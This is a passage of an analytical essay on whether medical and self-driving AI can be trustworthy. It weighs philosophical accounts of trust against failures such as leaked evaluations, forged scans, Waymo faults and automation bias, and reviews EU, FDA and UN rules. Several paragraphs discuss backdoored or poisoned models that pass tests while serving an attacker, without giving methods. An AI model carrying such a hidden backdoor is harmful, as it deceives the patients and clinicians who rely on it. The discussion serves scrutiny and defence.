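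Since all the residents judged each case before seeing the AI's output, the experiment doesn't show that judging first reduces automation bias. But a hospital that uses this order can record each doctor's reading before and after seeing the AI's output. Once the correct diagnosis is known, it can count how often doctors switched from a wrong reading to a right one, and how often they did the reverse. Those counts would measure how well doctors check the AI on real patients, at the error rate of the tool the hospital uses.

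## What the failures show about machine trustworthiness

A hospital that counts how often its doctors correct the AI, and how often the AI misleads them, can estimate how reliable the two are together. It can't tell from that estimate alone whether the AI is trustworthy. Some philosophers think strong enough evidence of reliability would show that it is, others require something more, and a few think no machine could ever be trustworthy. The failures in medicine and driving weaken some of these views without affecting the others.

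### The argument from failure

A sceptic could argue as follows:

1. An AI system is trustworthy only if it is reliable in the conditions in which people use it.
2. Those conditions include attackers, leaks and change.
3. Current evidence does not establish that medical and driving AI is reliable in those conditions.
4. Therefore, nobody has yet earned the right to call these systems trustworthy.

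Step 1 is the least controversial. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, report that philosophers generally treat reliability as necessary for trustworthiness, even when they think trustworthiness requires much more. Nobody should rely on a doctor who keeps misreading scans, however kind the doctor is. The step doesn't specify how reliable a system must be, because that depends on its job. An error rate that is acceptable in software that sorts scans by urgency could be far too high in software that sends patients home.

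Step 2 wrongly groups change and attackers together. Change is certainly a condition of use, since hospitals replace scanners and carmakers update software. It is less clear that attackers are, because there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone changing a patient's diagnosis by manipulating a model, or using an adversarial example against a car in ordinary traffic. Whether to count them depends on the setting. A medical assistant that searches outside documents reads text written by strangers every day, while a scanner on a well-protected network may never produce an image that someone alters.

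Data leakage fits this step badly. Evaluation leakage happens before release and weakens the evidence of reliability, so it belongs in step 3. Privacy leakage does happen in use, but a model can leak patients' data while getting every diagnosis right. A sceptic who wants to count privacy leakage as a failure of trustworthiness needs another premise, that trustworthiness also requires protecting the people whose records trained the model.

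Step 3 is too sweeping. Researchers confirmed the developer's accuracy figures for the revised sepsis model at four health systems, and Waymo's crash record supports a claim about safety on city streets. The step does hold for many narrower claims, such as the claim that Waymo's cars can handle freeway construction zones. It also describes only the evidence about these systems, so a model that nobody has tested properly may still turn out to be excellent.

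The conclusion is therefore about what people are entitled to claim. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence*, an article on misplaced trust, explains why this matters even when the outcome is good, using the example of a patient who trusts a trustworthy AI merely because it is convenient. The patient gets sound advice, but the same habit would lead them to trust a dangerous system. Similarly, a hospital that buys a model because of a score inflated by leakage is lucky if the model turns out to be good.

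Calling a particular system trustworthy for a particular use requires evidence about how it handles the changes it will encounter in that use and the attacks that people could plausibly carry out there. If privacy is part of trustworthiness, it also requires evidence about data leaks.

### Can a machine be trustworthy at all?

In *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, Hatherley accepts that AI can be reliable but denies that it can be trustworthy. He imagines a burglar who has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday and plans a break-in around her routine. The burglar relies on her, but it would be odd to say he trusts her the way a patient trusts a doctor who has supported him through 15 years of illness.

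Hatherley draws on several accounts of how trust differs from reliance. In some, trusting someone involves believing that they have goodwill towards us or take our interests into account. In others, it involves judging that they ought to do what we trust them to do, so that we can blame them if they don't. An AI has no motives, and if it misdiagnosed a patient, people would blame its designers, the doctor or the hospital. Hatherley concludes that the European Union's experts should talk about reliable AI instead of trustworthy AI.

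The failures don't affect this argument, which would apply equally to a model that never made a mistake. They do limit Hatherley's related claim that if AI outperforms doctors in key tasks, doctors will be obliged to defer to it, which would leave patients relying on something they can't trust. An AI that outperforms doctors on average may still do worse than them on scans from a new scanner or scans that an attacker has altered, so the obligation can't cover every case.

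In *Medical AI*, Mainz gives three replies to Hatherley. The first is that at least one philosophical account of trust between agents allows medical AI to be trustworthy. The second is that even if that account is wrong, it doesn't matter much, because we mostly care that medical AI is reliable. The third is that trusting someone does not in itself place them under a moral obligation.

Hatherley's own example gives this last reply some support. He grants that someone who trusts a dermatologist to remove their wisdom teeth has made a mistake, and presumably the dermatologist has no duty to try. So a doctor's duty to a patient could come from agreeing to treat them rather than from the patient's trust.

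The failures limit Mainz's claim that reliability is what we *mostly* care about. A patient whose cancer diagnosis leaks out of a model has good reason to care about more than how accurately it reads scans. This example doesn't refute the claim, because "mostly" allows for other concerns.

### Trust as well-founded reliance

Hardly anyone can follow the calculations that lead a large neural network to a diagnosis, so some philosophers and computer scientists want to make networks more transparent. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, describe a major alternative, computational reliabilism, which Durán developed with other colleagues. On this view, a person can be justified in believing a network's output without understanding how the network produced it, as long as the process is reliable. People similarly rely on their eyesight without knowing how the retina works.

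*Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* lists four kinds of evidence that Durán and Jongsma use to judge whether a medical AI is reliable. The failures weaken each of them:

| Evidence of reliability | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Networks scored about 95% on random labels when slices of the same brain were in both training and test data |
| Robustness analysis | A network made no errors on 20 million random points, but a deliberate search still found some |
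| Record of past use | Waymo's school bus fault arrived in an update, after the fleet had driven many millions of miles |
| Expert knowledge | Radiologists often accepted wrong suggestions from an AI |

None of this refutes computational reliabilism, because a defender can reply that a leaky test was never proper validation, and that good evidence of one kind can make up for bad evidence of another. But the failures show that gathering the evidence is much harder than listing the kinds of evidence to gather.

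A deeper difficulty is deciding what counts as the process. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and it affects every theory that ties justified belief to reliable processes. Suppose a model is right about 95% of authentic scans and always wrong about forged ones, and one scan in ten is forged. The process is 95% reliable if we define it as "the model reads an authentic scan", but 85.5% reliable if we define it as "the model reads whatever arrives on the screen". The radiologist can't tell which scans are forged, so she should use the second figure. The process she relies on therefore includes the hospital's network, and testing the model alone won't measure that process's reliability.

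Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, starts from what people want when they rely on AI. Their reliance should be appropriate, so that they follow the AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. It should be efficient, so that checking doesn't take too much time and attention. It should also be calibrated, or based on what the system can actually do, including its accuracy, safety and robustness.

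Ferrario treats trust as a measure of how someone relies on a system, not as something separate from reliance. Other things being equal, people trust a system more if they monitor it less, or if they are more confident that relying on it will be worthwhile. He imagines a lung specialist, Bob, who uses an AI to look for COVID-19 in X-rays. Bob follows and overrules the AI as appropriately as his colleagues do, but he keeps consulting its documentation and asking for second opinions, so he trusts it less than they do.

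One advantage of this account is that researchers can measure what it describes. They already do this in the automation bias experiments by counting how often people accept wrong advice. The account also doesn't require a machine to have goodwill.

Because a model's performance can degrade, even people who trust it need to keep checking enough of its output to notice. Suppose a model is wrong about 2% of scans, and a doctor carefully rereads 100 of them each month. She will find about two errors. If a scanner update raises the error rate to 8%, she will find about eight, which should prompt an investigation. If she had come to trust the model and reread only 10 scans a month, she would expect to find fewer than one error a month even after the update, with a 43% chance of finding none in the first month. She would then have too little evidence to recognize promptly that she should stop trusting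 the model.

Ferrario describes a hospital whose rules require Bob to keep making certain checks however confident he becomes, and argues that Bob's trust can still grow with his confidence. The example suggests that hospitals should set a minimum level of monitoring instead of leaving it to each doctor's sense of how well things are going.

### More than reliability

In *Intentional machines*, Starke and colleagues (2022) defend trust in medical AI against the charges that it is conceptually confused and that it is dangerous. They argue that an AI system can have intentions in a limited, technical sense, because its developers built their own purposes into it. People can then assess the system's reliability, competence and intentions. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* explains reliability as whether the system works under the specified conditions, competence as how well it performs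 a particular task, and intentions as whether the purposes built into it are compatible with the user's.

Backdoors show why the third aspect, intentions, is useful. A backdoored model can pass ordinary tests of reliability and competence yet serve the purposes of whoever poisoned it. Most people would think a backdoor much worse than a very rare error, and intentions help to explain why. Judged on reliability alone, a backdoor that never appeared in the test data would look the same as such an error.

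However, several people's purposes may shape a language model's answer. The developer trained the model, another company may have written its system prompt, and a stranger may have planted a sentence in a document it retrieved. A doctor who examines only the developer's intentions could miss the ones that matter. Critics can also object that this kind of trust is really trust in people. Durán and Pozzi's survey includes a similar view, that we trust the designers and developers but not the AI.

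Zanotti and colleagues avoid the question of machine motives by proposing a separate notion of trust for AI. Like trust between people, it matters because the person who trusts is vulnerable, and it requires more than reliability. The additional requirement may be goodwill or a sense of obligation in people, but in AI it consists of features such as fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy. The researchers cite systems that detect skin cancer well in testing but do significantly worse on dark skin.

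Privacy leakage is good evidence for this account, since a reliable model can still violate the privacy of people in its training data. But the account's requirements can conflict. Training image classifiers to resist attacks made membership inference easier in some experiments, and training with privacy protection can reduce accuracy. Zanotti and colleagues acknowledge a similar trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Their account identifies the requirements for trustworthiness but doesn't specify how much accuracy a hospital should give up for privacy.

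The ethical features need evidence, just as accuracy does. A model that treats two groups of patients equally in testing may stop doing so when a hospital changes scanners or starts serving a different population.

### Trusting the institution behind the machine

De Proost and Pozzi (2024), in *Why we should talk about institutional (dis)trustworthiness and medical machine learning*, shift attention to the organisations that use AI. They build on the philosopher Katherine Hawley's view that trusting someone to do something means believing they have committed to doing it and relying on them to do it. If a colleague often gives you her leftover lunch, you may come to rely on it, but you can't accuse her of betrayal on the day she finishes her meal, because she never committed to sharing it.

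Hawley thought people could do without the distinction between trustworthiness and reliability for groups and institutions. De Proost and Pozzi disagree, because patients depend on hospitals and can reasonably feel betrayed by them. They argue that people can properly distrust an institution they rely on, since a patient may have nowhere else to go. People can also distrust an institution that lacks a commitment it ought to have, such as giving suitable care to everyone.

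De Proost and Pozzi's main example is NarxCare, American software that estimates how likely a patient is to misuse opioids. Doctors may believe its score over the patient's account of their pain, and the patient has no effective way to find out what produced the score or to clear their record. De Proost and Pozzi call this kind of problem institutional opacity. It would remain a problem even if the score were fairly accurate, because a wrongly classified patient could not challenge it.

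Many of the failures support this approach, because organisations could have prevented or reduced them. Hospitals have often protected the privacy of scans while neglecting their integrity, and many learn that a model's performance is declining mainly through informal complaints and occasional audits. Membership inference can expose some groups, such as patients with Medicaid, more than others. If a hospital released a model without checking for such differences, those patients would have reason to doubt the hospital's commitment to them.

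The approach is limited because commitment doesn't guarantee knowledge. A hospital could be completely committed to its patients and still buy a backdoored model that passed every test the hospital knew how to run. Its good intentions would affect how much we blamed it but wouldn't make the model safer.

### Objections to the argument

Doctors and drivers also make these kinds of mistakes. Radiologists misdiagnosed most of the forged CT scans, and human drivers illegally pass school buses. If trustworthiness required resistance to every attack, no person would be trustworthy. This is a good reason to compare a machine with whatever would replace it instead of holding it to an absolute standard.

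The comparison still has to include how the errors are distributed. A tired radiologist in one hospital doesn't cause mistakes in another, but every copy of a model has the same weaknesses. Machines also fail in cases that people find easy, such as reading a speed limit sign with a strip of tape on it. Passengers therefore can't judge when they should worry by how difficult a situation seems to them.

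Failing under sabotage doesn't make a device untrustworthy if the sabotage is difficult or its effects are easy to discover. Nobody calls a car unreliable because a criminal could cut its brake lines. But society expects products to resist attacks that are easy and foreseeable. After someone put cyanide in Tylenol capsules in 1982 and killed seven people in the Chicago area, the FDA began to require tamper-resistant packaging for many medicines. Putting a sticker on a road sign is also easy, and it requires no access to the car. Planting a backdoor in a scanner's software is much harder, so it is more reasonable to leave that risk out of the standard, at least for a small clinic that nobody has a reason to target.

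A more practical objection is that ordinary errors may do far more harm than attacks. Suppose a group of hospitals scans 5,000 patients with cancer each year, and a software update lowers its model's sensitivity from 90% to 88%. The model would then miss 100 more cancers a year. Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year that someone poisons the model and halves its sensitivity for the whole year. On average, this risk would add about 23 missed cancers a year. The expected harm from an attack would be larger than that from the update if the attack's annual probability were above about 4.4%.

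Nobody knows how likely attacks are, and they could become more likely as they become more profitable. But on present evidence, most hospitals should probably worry more about scanner updates than about poisoning. This affects where they should spend their money, but it doesn't show that their AI is trustworthy, because ordinary errors also make it less trustworthy.

Developers could also limit what they promise, and *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) offers a precise way to do so. It treats robustness as relative to a target that should stay stable, the amount the target may vary, and a specified range of changes in something else. On this view, "the model is robust" is incomplete. A developer could instead claim that sensitivity stays within three percentage points when images come from any of five named scanners, which someone else could test.

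This is the best of the objections, because it replaces a vague claim with one that evidence can support. A bridge with a weight limit can be trustworthy even if a heavier lorry would break it. But a stated condition protects people only if someone can tell whether it holds, as a driver can by finding out what the lorry weighs. A robotaxi operator can suspend its service when snow is forecast, but a radiologist can't see that a scan is forged. Waymo's cars sometimes failed to detect that they were in a construction zone, so a rule to avoid such zones would not have been enough.

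Engineers can make some of the conditions for a model's reliability checkable. For example, a scanner could attach a digital signature to each image that would no longer match if anyone altered the image afterwards. A hospital could then require that the model be used only on scans with a valid signature. The signature would still not reveal forgeries made before signing or backdoors in the model.

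### What European officials mean by trustworthy

The European Commission's expert group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in 2019. As Zanotti and colleagues describe them, the guidelines have seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental wellbeing
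- accountability

Accuracy and resistance to attack both come under the second item, so this notion of trustworthiness is much broader than reliability. One member of the group, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", for much the same reason as Hatherley. The guidelines are voluntary and rely on organisations to assess themselves. They set no minimum accuracy or maximum attack success rate, so two developers could both claim to follow them after very different tests.

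The EU's AI Act turned some of these ideas into law. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. In the instructions for use, providers must state how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also guard against data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The article sets no numerical thresholds, so much depends on technical standards and on the people who assess each system.

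These duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, a group that included medical devices in the original Act. Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars, which fall under vehicle law, but the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

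### What the FDA asks for

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices. It was still a draft on 1 October 2026, when the agency made finalising it one of its top priorities for the next 12 months, according to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. The previous year's agenda had put it on the lower-priority list. Even final guidance would be recommendations, not binding law.

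The draft names seven threats, which Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices* explains:

- data poisoning
- inferring details from a model, or copying it
- inputs crafted to deceive the model
- data leakage
- overfitting, in which a model fits its training data too closely
- bias that someone introduces by manipulating the training data or in other ways
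- performance drift that someone causes by changing the underlying data

The list includes bias and drift as things an attacker might cause, although both usually arise without one. It omits prompt injection, which is surprising now that so many medical systems use language models.

Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* explains that manufacturers of devices that meet the legal definition of a "cyber device" must already address security goals such as integrity and confidentiality. The draft connects the AI threats to these duties.

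The draft asks for validation studies as evidence of performance. Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations* notes that the draft also covers when the combined performance of the human and the device should affect a study's design. This is sensible because doctors in experiments often accept wrong advice. The draft would also require labels to list model inputs, performance data and all known limitations, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*. These measures concern reliability under stated conditions, which has the weakness already described. A label can warn doctors about an unsupported scanner, but it can't help them recognise a forged scan, and it can't disclose a weakness the manufacturer doesn't know about.

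The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), lets a manufacturer describe future modifications and how it will test them, and have the agency review the plan in advance. This covers changes the manufacturer makes to the device, but not a hospital's decision to buy a different scanner.

The agency has reduced the number of products that need its review. Its January 2026 guidance on software that supports clinicians' decisions no longer discusses automation bias or the urgency of a decision as factors in whether the software counts as a medical device. Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) concludes that clinicians will be able to use software in more ways without it qualifying as a device. Clinicians become a more important safeguard for such software, even though experiments have repeatedly found that they miss its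 errors.

Generative AI is harder to test because users can ask it almost anything, and it may answer similar questions differently. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about how to regulate it. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a proposal to assess such devices somewhat like doctors in training. The devices would first undergo benchmark tests of knowledge, safety and communication. Manufacturers would then have to confirm the devices' performance in real or clinically representative conditions. For example, a device could run in the background without affecting care, and some might need a randomised trial.

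The comparison with doctors is weak because a medical exam works partly on the assumption that a person who answers difficult questions correctly can usually handle the easy ones, but language models can have strange gaps, such as a tendency to prefer whichever guideline they are shown first. Benchmark questions can also leak into training data, which makes the clinical stage the more important one. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that manufacturers may have to monitor the underlying general-purpose model as well as their own product. The paper is not even draft guidance and sets no requirements yet.

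### UN rules for cars

UN Regulation 155, adopted in 2020, covers vehicle cybersecurity. An approval authority first certifies how a carmaker manages cyber risks, then approves each vehicle type. The carmaker has to assess the risks, test its countermeasures and keep monitoring for attacks once the cars are on the road. Most of the regulation's example threats, including false satellite messages, involve a vehicle's computers, wiring and communications. A sticker on a stop sign doesn't interfere with any of these, so a carmaker could protect them very well without ever measuring how its cameras respond to altered signs.

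Newer UN rules on automated driving systems, drafted for adoption in 2026, take a broader approach. Manufacturers must provide a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Authorities also audit how the company manages safety, test the vehicle on tracks and roads, and require reports once it is in service. Of the official approaches, this one comes closest to providing the evidence required by the corrected argument from failure, because it continues after release. It still depends on the scenarios that the manufacturer and the authorities think of, which may not include an unexpected combination of features like the one behind Waymo's school bus fault.

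The United States does not apply these UN regulations. Carmakers there certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the regulator investigates possible defects and seeks recalls when it finds them.
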